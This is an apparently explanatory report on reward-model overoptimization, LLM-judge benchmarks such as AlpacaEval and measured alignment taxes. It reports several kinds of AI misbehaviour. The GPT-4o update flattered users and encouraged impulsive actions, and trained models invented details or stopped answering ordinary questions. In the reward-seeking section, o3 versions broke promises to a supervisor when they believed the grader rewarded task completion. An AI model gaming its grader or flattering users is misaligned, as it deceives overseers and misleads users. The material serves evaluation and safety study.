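In reinforcement learning, a slightly better reward model can move the peak a long way. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower β. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5, or from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence follows from n:

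KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, so d is 1.35. For n = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d is 2.43. The table shows what happens if α is 1, β is 0.35 and, for simplicity, the proxy score equals d.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.71 |
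| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.16 | −0.34 |

The gold score peaks at d = 1.43, or about 20 answers per prompt. Going from 16 answers to 1,000 raises the proxy score by 1.08 points but halves the gain in quality. At 60,000 answers the proxy score is the highest in the table, yet the answers are worse than the original model's.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model than best-of-n sampling does for the same gain, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how hard different methods have optimized.

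### Why quality can fall

Random errors in the proxy explain only part of the pattern. Choosing the highest-scoring answer partly selects for lucky errors, so the score exaggerates the improvement. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is

gain in proxy score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the error variance is half the quality variance, quality rises by two-thirds of a point for each extra point of proxy score.

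Quality can fall only if the proxy's errors change as the answers change. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may give higher scores to longer answers without limit. The language model will then write answers far longer than any in that data, past the point where extra length helps.

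### Flat quality and lost answers

The KL penalty that developers normally use in RLHF can keep a model from reaching the fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models with such a penalty, using proxies built on the same two model families. Two larger reward models supplied the gold score. The proxy score rose steadily, while the gold score levelled off and barely fell. The researchers measured how much of the rise was empty:

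unsupported share = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pair of models. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

The gold score can stay flat while a model gets much worse at some tasks. Wang and colleagues asked the trained models about some 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels and other things. The Qwen proxy had scored invented details above honest uncertainty, and models trained on it invented details 97% to 100% of the time. Models trained on the Llama proxy invented details much less often, but they also stopped answering many ordinary factual questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Their share of correct answers fell from 41% to 21% for the Qwen model and from 35% to 2% for the Llama model. The gold score did not reflect this loss, because the researchers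 tracked it on a general set of prompts.

Using a language model as the grader doesn't prevent overoptimization either. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell about 22 points from its peak.

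### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no reward model to exploit, but it does raise a score of its own, in which c is a constant that sets how strongly training holds the model to the original:

implicit reward = c × ln(probability under the steered model / probability under the original)

DPO puts this score into the Bradley-Terry loss that normally trains a reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this also leads to overoptimization. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of c. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. When c was low, most runs did best after only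 a quarter of the training data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d. The evidence for a peak is therefore stronger than the evidence for that formula. Rafailov and colleagues also found that a DPO model's win rate was only weakly related to how accurately its implicit reward ranked pairs of answers. A developer can't find the peak from the training figures alone and has to test answers from several saved versions of the model.

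### How much optimization the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the possible gain. Suppose the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the steered model may move a KL divergence of K from the original, and the preference data contain M comparisons. Each prompt makes only a share p of all possible answers relevant. Then

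gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The K part holds because a model that stays close to the original can't greatly favour the best answers. The other part comes from the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Even a perfect method can do no better than pick the best of those, and the best of m normally distributed values is about σ√(2 ln m) above average.

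If the KL divergence K is larger than about ln(pM), the excess can't bring any further gain and risks overoptimization. The useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by ln 10, or about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score rose almost linearly with √(ln M), which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. ln M fit almost as well for that proxy but less well for the larger ones. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, so the benefit may come partly from more varied prompts.

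Developers can't use the theory to choose a KL value at which to stop. Nobody knows p for real prompts, and the tests involved choosing or reweighting existing answers instead of training a model. Wang and colleagues' results still support the general point. With best-of-64 sampling, the unsupported share of the proxy gain averaged 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for those trained on 20,000 and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

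### How optimization increases sycophancy

Preference training makes a behaviour more common if answers with that behaviour tend to score higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this result for agreement with a user's false belief. Ideal RLHF training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/c), where r is the answer's reward and c is the weight of the KL penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

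Suppose the original model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, agreeing answers score 0.5 points higher than correcting ones, and c is 0.5. Training multiplies the weight of the agreeing answers by e^(0.5/0.5), or 2.72, relative to the rest. Their share becomes

0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) = 54%

If c is 0.25, the share becomes 76%. But if the original model agreed only 1% of the time, a c of 0.5 would raise that to 2.7%. The effect is largest when the original model's answers are fairly evenly split between agreeing and not agreeing.

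The reward is biased because the people who compare answers may prefer a supportive answer or share the user's mistaken belief. To find out how common this bias is, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made the language model agree more often on those prompts and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

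Wang and colleagues' results fit this account. Their proxies scored sycophantic answers about the same as other answers, and training on those proxies did not make the models noticeably more sycophantic. RLHF therefore doesn't always increase sycophancy. The effect depends on which answers the reward model scores higher, which a developer can check before training by scoring matched pairs of answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them.

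### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's ordinary checks missed such a change in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

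OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. The automatic evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The small number of users who received the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to trust the positive results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

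The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects of these changes. Its A/B tests also used thumbs ratings. If users reward agreement, training on their ratings will produce a more agreeable model, and that model will score higher in a test based on the same ratings.

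### Models that follow the grader

The experiments with proxies assume that a model answers the same way whether or not anyone is scoring it. A model may instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

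In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured a model's reward-seeking by changing what it believed about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

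A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the research, includes a simpler example. A late version answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

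These versions of o3 are not the released model, and the study measured honesty and coding style, not general answer quality. But reward-seeking could distort any measurement of the alignment tax. If preference training makes a model try harder when it suspects a test, its evaluation scores will overstate how well it performs for ordinary users. Comparing it with the original model won't remove this error if the original behaves the same in tests and in ordinary use. Adding and removing signs of grading in the prompt can sometimes reveal the difference, but a capable model may recognize that as a test too.

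### Checking for overoptimization

**The developer should keep one reward model out of the steering** and not use it to train the model, filter the training data or choose between versions. An evaluator outside the company should find out which reward model the developer used and pick an unrelated one. If possible, the reward model kept for evaluation should also come from a different family than the steered model. Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high. This bias hardly changed with optimization, so subtracting the original model's score removes most of it.

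The developer saves a version of the model at regular intervals, has each version answer the same prompts, and plots both scores against the KL divergence. Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on the original model's answers puts them on a common scale. For best-of-n sampling, the formula based on n gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence. If a model always writes the same answer, for example, choosing among 1,000 copies changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

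**Developers should look for the point where the scores diverge.** If the training score has risen by 1.5 standard deviations and the held-out score by 0.9, the unsupported share is 1 − 0.9/1.5, or 40%. If the held-out score stays flat while the training score keeps rising, further training probably isn't improving the answers. If the held-out score falls, the developer should consider going back to the version at the peak. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge can't cause such a fall, because it would shift the whole curve by the same amount. A held-out judge whose errors change as the answers change could still cause one, so people should compare some answers from before and after the peak.

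If the developer uses the held-out score to choose a version, that version's score will also be slightly too high. The developer needs fresh prompts, and preferably another judge, for the final comparison with the original model.

Overoptimization can occur even when two reward models' scores rise together, because reward models trained on similar data share errors. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to real training. Wang and colleagues' two gold reward models, which come from the same series, had a correlation of 0.925. A developer therefore also needs tests that don't depend on a reward model, such as factual questions with known answers, questions about things that don't exist, and questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer.

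## Comparing answers head to head with AlpacaEval

A reward model scores each answer by itself, while a language model acting as a judge (an LLM judge) compares the original and steered models' answers side by side. AlpacaEval is a popular test that uses an LLM judge. Researchers first used it to track progress on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. More recently, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made it the main test of a new version of DPO in *SP2DPO*.

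### How the test works

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, including requests for information and for code. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the procedure:

1. The model under test and a fixed baseline model answer every instruction. The baseline is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023.
2. For each instruction, a judge reads the two answers in random order. The judge is also GPT-4 Turbo.
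3. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one.
4. The average of these probabilities is the win rate.

If the probabilities on three instructions were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the win rate would be 53%. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 40% into 60%.

The order is random because LLM judges often favour an answer for its position. Random order keeps this bias from favouring either model over many instructions, but the bias still distorts individual verdicts. A developer can reduce the distortion by asking the judge twice, once in each order, and averaging the results. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by counting contradictory preferences, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, using both orders produced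 17% to 44% fewer contradictions than random order. Using both orders didn't help with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose preferences depended on the order in at least one of the three comparisons for over 96% of instructions.

### The original model as the baseline

The AlpacaEval leaderboard compares every model with GPT-4 Turbo so that it can rank many models cheaply. The original model is a better baseline for measuring an alignment tax. If the steered model has a 50% win rate against the original, there is no measured change, and a lower rate suggests a tax.

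*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) used AlpacaEval to compare each preference-trained model with the same model without that training, on the 805 instructions and with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. All the models answered at a temperature of zero, which can hide a loss in quality here as it can on a benchmark.

Comparing the steered and unsteered models separately with GPT-4 Turbo would waste much of the data, especially for a weak model. The original 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model has a win rate of only 2.6% against GPT-4 Turbo, so even if steering ruined every answer, the score would fall by just 2.6 points.

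A strong baseline causes the same problem for better models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a similar test. OpenAI's o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the prompts, so with o3 as the baseline, those prompts can't be used to rank the others. Even with the most informative baseline, two models got the same verdict on 39% of prompts.

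These wasted comparisons raise the number of prompts a test needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model gives the better answer on 55% of prompts, a direct comparison needs 617 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A comparison through a third model needs between 1,012 and 1,372, depending on which model is used. They recommend a direct comparison whenever a study has a natural baseline, such as the existing method that a new one modifies.

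Indirect comparisons can also give the wrong answer because judges are inconsistent. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. If the judge were consistent, GPT-4 Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. A four-point discrepancy could hide a moderate tax or create a false one. Preferences were also contradictory on 8.5% of instructions among three similar models, compared with 4.0% among three clearly different ones. A steered model is usually very similar to its original.

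### Removing the effect of length

LLM judges, like some reward models, tend to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues correct for this by estimating what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(tested model preferred) = σ(m + φ × tanh(g/s) + kγ)

Here σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model.

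- **The model term, m,** is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- **The length term** depends on g, the tested answer's length minus the baseline answer's, and on s, the standard deviation of these differences across the instructions. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the first few extra sentences matter more than later ones.
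- **The instruction term** combines γ, the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline model, with k, which measures how much the tested model's advantage depends on that difficulty.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit m, φ and k to the verdicts on one model, so adding a new model doesn't change older scores. Finally they set the length term to zero, calculate the probability for each instruction, and average:

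length-controlled win rate = average of σ(m + kγ)

Suppose two models' answers are equally good, so m and k are zero, and φ is 0.8. If the steered model's answer to an instruction is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, and the judge prefers that answer with probability σ(0.61), or about 65%. Setting the length term to zero removes this advantage and brings the probability to σ(0) = 50%.

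The length correction can also reveal a drop in quality that the raw win rate hides. If the steered model's answers are longer but somewhat worse, with m = −0.3, the judge still prefers them with probability σ(−0.3 + 0.61), or 58%, which looks like an improvement. Without the length term, the probability is σ(−0.3), or 43%.

The leaderboard's difficulty estimates apply to GPT-4 Turbo, so they don't carry over when the original model is the baseline. The simplest solution is to leave out the instruction term, which Dubois and colleagues included mainly to make the estimate more precise. The length-controlled win rate is then σ(m).

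### How well the correction worked in 2024

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by prompting the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo with its standard prompt.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
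| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

The prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points but its length-controlled rate by only 10. For Mixtral, the difference almost disappeared with length control. Claude 2.1's length-controlled rate still varied by 12 points. This doesn't necessarily mean the correction failed, because a model that tries to be brief may leave out something useful, and a good measure should then score it lower.

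The researchers also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Controlling for answer length raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. Both correlations are high, and the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The largest changes in rank made sense. A version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places, while several open models that were trained on preferences and wrote long answers fell eight places.

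### How well AlpacaEval tracks people now

The correlation of 0.98 was measured on models from early 2024. Xu and colleagues compared the AlpacaEval win rates of 20 models with a style-adjusted Chatbot Arena ranking based on votes up to September 2024. The correlation was 0.81 for raw win rates and 0.95 for length-controlled ones. These models are now old too. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official leaderboard has not changed since December 2024 and includes no leading model released in 2026.

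More recent evidence from Arena-Hard-v2.0 is less encouraging. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared its rankings of 22 models with Chatbot Arena scores from September 2025. They used Kendall's tau, a stricter correlation based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau averaged 0.48, which means the judge and the voters agreed on the order of about 74% of pairs. For length-controlled AlpacaEval, Xu and colleagues had found a tau of 0.82, or agreement on about 91% of pairs.

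The choice of baseline doesn't explain the low agreement. When the judge compared all 22 models directly with one another, tau was still 0.50, and across five judges it ranged from 0.33 to 0.51. The comparison with AlpacaEval isn't entirely fair, since the prompts and models differ, but it shows that a high correlation from 2024 doesn't guarantee that an LLM judge's verdicts on newer models are reliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran part of their experiment on AlpacaEval, but did not compare those results with human votes.

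AlpacaEval's instructions, which Dubois and colleagues describe as relatively simple, may be another weakness. If a strong model and its steered version both answer a simple request correctly, the judge has little except style to compare.

### Other tests of answer quality

Developers often report AlpacaEval together with one or more of three similar tests.

| Test | Prompts | Who judges | Main weakness for measuring a tax |
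|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users; version 2.0 adds 250 creative-writing prompts | An LLM judge compares each answer with a baseline model's | Fewer prompts than AlpacaEval |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-part conversations in eight categories | An LLM judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 | Too few prompts, and scores near the maximum |
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever users ask | Users vote between two anonymous models | Too expensive to repeat for every version of a model |

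Arena-Hard is the most useful of these for strong models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* describes how language models picked its challenging prompts from large collections of real conversations. A developer can replace Arena-Hard's baseline with the original model, as with AlpacaEval.

MT-Bench has become too easy. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave ten models' answers an average score of 9.58 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers an average of 7.64, so MT-Bench scores are comparable only when they come from the same judge.

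Chatbot Arena avoids the faults of LLM judges by using human voters, but they respond to style as well. In 2024 its operators adjusted the ranking for answer length and for the number of headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS (2024) reported that GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini then fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. A steered model could therefore win votes by formatting its answers more heavily, without giving better information.

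People also disagree about open-ended answers, which limits how well any judge can match them. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared pairs of arguments. Two people chose the same argument only 56% of the time, barely more than chance. An LLM judge agreed with the majority on 72% of pairs. A judge that often disagrees with one human rater is therefore not necessarily a bad judge.

### Judges that put style above facts

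Length is only one feature of style. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed one thing at a time in a fine-tuned Llama model's answers on Arena-Hard and measured how much the model's score fell.

| Change to every answer | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| An irritating, sarcastic tone | 96% |

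Making an important fact wrong in every answer hurt the AlpacaEval results much less than making the answers brief or rude. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is a small model that may have missed many of the errors, so a stronger judge might penalise them more. The concise answers may also have lost useful detail. Even so, a developer can't assume that a judge will detect a loss of accuracy.

Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate each answer's overall quality and, separately, its style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across four judges, the overall ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. This is weaker evidence than the edited answers, because a judge that likes an answer for any reason may also rate its style highly.

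Judges' preference for style makes win rates a poor substitute for tests with an answer key. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.40 with HELM, a collection of tests with known answers.

Suppose a judge prefers the warmer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, and a warm model gives new wrong answers to 7.4% of factual questions, close to the increase Ibrahim and colleagues measured. Even if the judge counted every new error as a loss, the warm model would win 0.926 × 60%, or 56%, of the comparisons. The developer would report a negative alignment tax even though the model had become less accurate.

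Length control doesn't fix this, because it doesn't adjust for tone or formatting. Developers can add measurable features such as the number of headers and lists to the regression, as Chatbot Arena's operators did. Huang and colleagues found that their method of correcting reward models for length also works for such formatting and for GPT-4 judges. Tone is harder to correct for because it can't be counted. A developer can instead rewrite the original model's answers in the new tone, without changing the facts, and have the judge compare them with the steered model's. Both sets of answers then have a similar tone, so the judge has to base its choice on other differences.

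Judges can also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. Researchers have obtained high win rates by giving the same irrelevant answer to every instruction. Ordinary steering is unlikely to produce such an answer, but training or selecting a model for its AlpacaEval score could exploit similar weaknesses.

### When length is part of the behaviour

The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the answers being compared were the same length. If a developer has deliberately made a model concise, users will never see those longer answers. Length control may also remove part of a real difference in quality from the score, such as a loss when shorter answers omit a safety warning or a necessary step, or a gain when the developer has taught the model to explain its reasoning.

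The raw win rate also can't show whether a change in length improved the answers, because the judge is biased toward longer ones. A developer who changes length deliberately has to decide what users need from an answer and check for it directly, for example by listing the facts a good answer to each prompt must contain.

Refusals create a related problem because they are short and usually lose to a helpful answer, so the regression may wrongly attribute some of these losses to length. Dubois and colleagues produced an extreme version of this error by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. Their final method, which penalises large values of φ, lowered the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. Developers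 should therefore count refusals separately and calculate the length-controlled win rate both with and without them.

The regression also works poorly if the steered model's answers are always much shorter or always much longer. Without pairs of similar length, it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. A simple check is to use only prompts where the two answers have similar lengths. Ayyagari re-examined several AlpacaEval results using pairs whose lengths were within 25% of each other, together with a regression.

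Ayyagari's two methods of adjusting for length didn't always agree. Before the adjustment, all three judges that completed AlpacaEval ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. After it, the winner depended on the judge and the method, so the data don't show which model gives better answers at equal length.

### Detecting a small change

AlpacaEval's correlation with human votes was measured by ranking models whose win rates ranged from about 2% to 50%. Telling a model from a slightly worse version of itself is much harder. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* found that automatic rankings became much less reliable when the models were similar in quality.

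Chance is part of the reason. If the judge picks one winner for each of the 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/805), or 1.76 percentage points. The 95% margin is about ±3.5 points, so a win rate of 47% is compatible with no change. AlpacaEval has enough prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, but detecting a two-point difference would take about 3,900 prompts.

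Letting the judge express uncertainty can reduce the noise. Suppose steering ruins 6% of a model's answers and leaves the rest unchanged, for a true win rate of 47%. A judge forced to choose will pick randomly between identical answers, and the margin will be about ±3.4 points. If the developer instead counts identical answers as half a win each, the margin shrinks to ±0.8 points, and the 3-point loss is easy to detect. AlpacaEval's use of probabilities helps in a similar way when two answers are almost equally good, provided the judge's probabilities are close to 50%.

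The judge's verdict can also vary between runs. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on the same answers at a temperature of zero. On AlpacaEval, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts on 5.3% of comparisons, two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 9.7%, and two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 0.24%. A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, since it can repeat the same mistake every time.

Most of this variation cancelled out over hundreds of prompts, and no model's overall result against the baseline changed between a win and a loss. The choice of prompts caused much more uncertainty. With Gemini as the judge, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models on AlpacaEval were too small to be reliable, and the same number would have been too small with a perfectly consistent judge. A developer with a limited budget should usually add more prompts before adding more runs.

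The results varied more between judges than between runs of the same judge. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one seemed likely to be better, for instance because its maker sells it as the more capable version. With Gemini as the judge, 12 of these expectations held in all ten runs, across the three benchmarks. Only eight held in every run with every judge.

### What to report

A report of a judged win rate should include enough detail for readers to see whether style, chance or the choice of judge could explain it:

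- **Both win rates, with 95% confidence intervals.** The developer can estimate the intervals by drawing 805 prompts at random from the original 805, allowing repeats, and recalculating both rates each time. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The regression has to be fitted again for every draw.
- **The average length of each model's answers,** the number of refusals, and the share of pairs with similar lengths.
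- **The verdicts of at least two judges from different companies,** with their exact versions and instructions, and with each pair in both orders. If another language model wrote the training data, neither judge should come from that model's family, because judges tend to favour text like their own.

The two win rates together suggest what to examine next.

| Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | What to examine |
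|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | About 50% | Whether users want the longer answers |
| Below 50% | About 50% | Whether the shorter answers omit anything important |
| Above 50% | Below 50% | A loss of quality that extra length has hidden |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Whether the judge objects to errors or only to the new style |
| About 50% | About 50% | Errors that the judge may have missed |

Someone also has to read a sample of the answers. The documentation for tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval* warns that automatic judges may favour style over facts, and advises against using them in place of people for decisions such as whether to release a model. The precautions for having people check a reward model apply here too. A random sample of 50 pairs is enough to find a common problem but can miss a rare one. If none of the 50 contains a new error, the true rate could still be almost 6%. Pairs on which the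 two judges disagree are worth reading separately, because they often show which feature of the new style one judge is rewarding.

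## What preference training has cost in measured studies

Published measurements of the alignment tax range from a small gain to a loss of more than 30 points. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers trained, which model they used as the baseline and how they measured quality.

### InstructGPT: preferred by people, worse at reading

OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written and then applying RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time on prompts from OpenAI's customers. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

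However, RLHF lowered scores on several public benchmarks. The table shows scores for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few solved examples. The reading scores measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with that of the correct answer, and the translation score measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | After RLHF mixed with pretraining text |
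|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Some of these losses came from SFT rather than RLHF. On SQuAD, SFT accounts for about 4 of the 18 points lost and RLHF for the other 14. On HellaSwag, the whole loss appeared after SFT, and RLHF recovered a little of it. The split also depends on the prompt. On DROP without solved examples, the score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after SFT and then to 13.1 after RLHF, so most of the loss measured with that prompt appeared after SFT. These splits are approximate because OpenAI started RLHF from a variant of the SFT model that had also been trained on some pretraining text.

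The last column shows the recipe OpenAI called InstructGPT, which mixes pretraining text into RLHF. The mixing removed most of the losses, and raters liked the resulting model about as much as the version without it, which scored 18 points lower on SQuAD. A developer who measured only win rates would not have noticed the difference.

Customers might not have noticed the benchmark loss. Only about 18% of their prompts asked for classification or question answering, while 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of benchmark-style tasks, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. A benchmark loss is a real loss of skill, but its importance depends on how often users need that skill.

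Later work found similar losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which RLHF lowered scores on translation, reading and question answering, and merging models was the best remedy. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) instead focuses on selecting preference data that causes smaller losses.

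### Larger models and GPT-4

Anthropic's results a month later were more encouraging. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and averaged their accuracy on seven benchmarks. RLHF lowered the smaller models' scores, and the researchers called these losses "severe 'alignment taxes'". After RLHF, the two largest models scored higher when the prompt contained no examples and about the same when it did. RLHF also improved the Python scores of models already fine-tuned on code.

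The gain seems to have come mostly from RLHF making the large models' existing abilities easier to use. If RLHF had taught them new knowledge, they should have kept their lead when the versions with and without it were both given examples. Without preference training, a bare question may not be enough for a model to produce the right kind of answer, and a few examples show what is needed.

Bai and colleagues caution that model size alone may not explain the difference between small and large models, because they collected the preference data mainly with 52-billion-parameter models. The training answers therefore resembled what the largest model would already write. The small models had to learn from answers quite unlike their own, which may have caused some of their loss in performance.

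OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports almost no change for a much stronger model. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after, though scores on individual exams moved in both directions.

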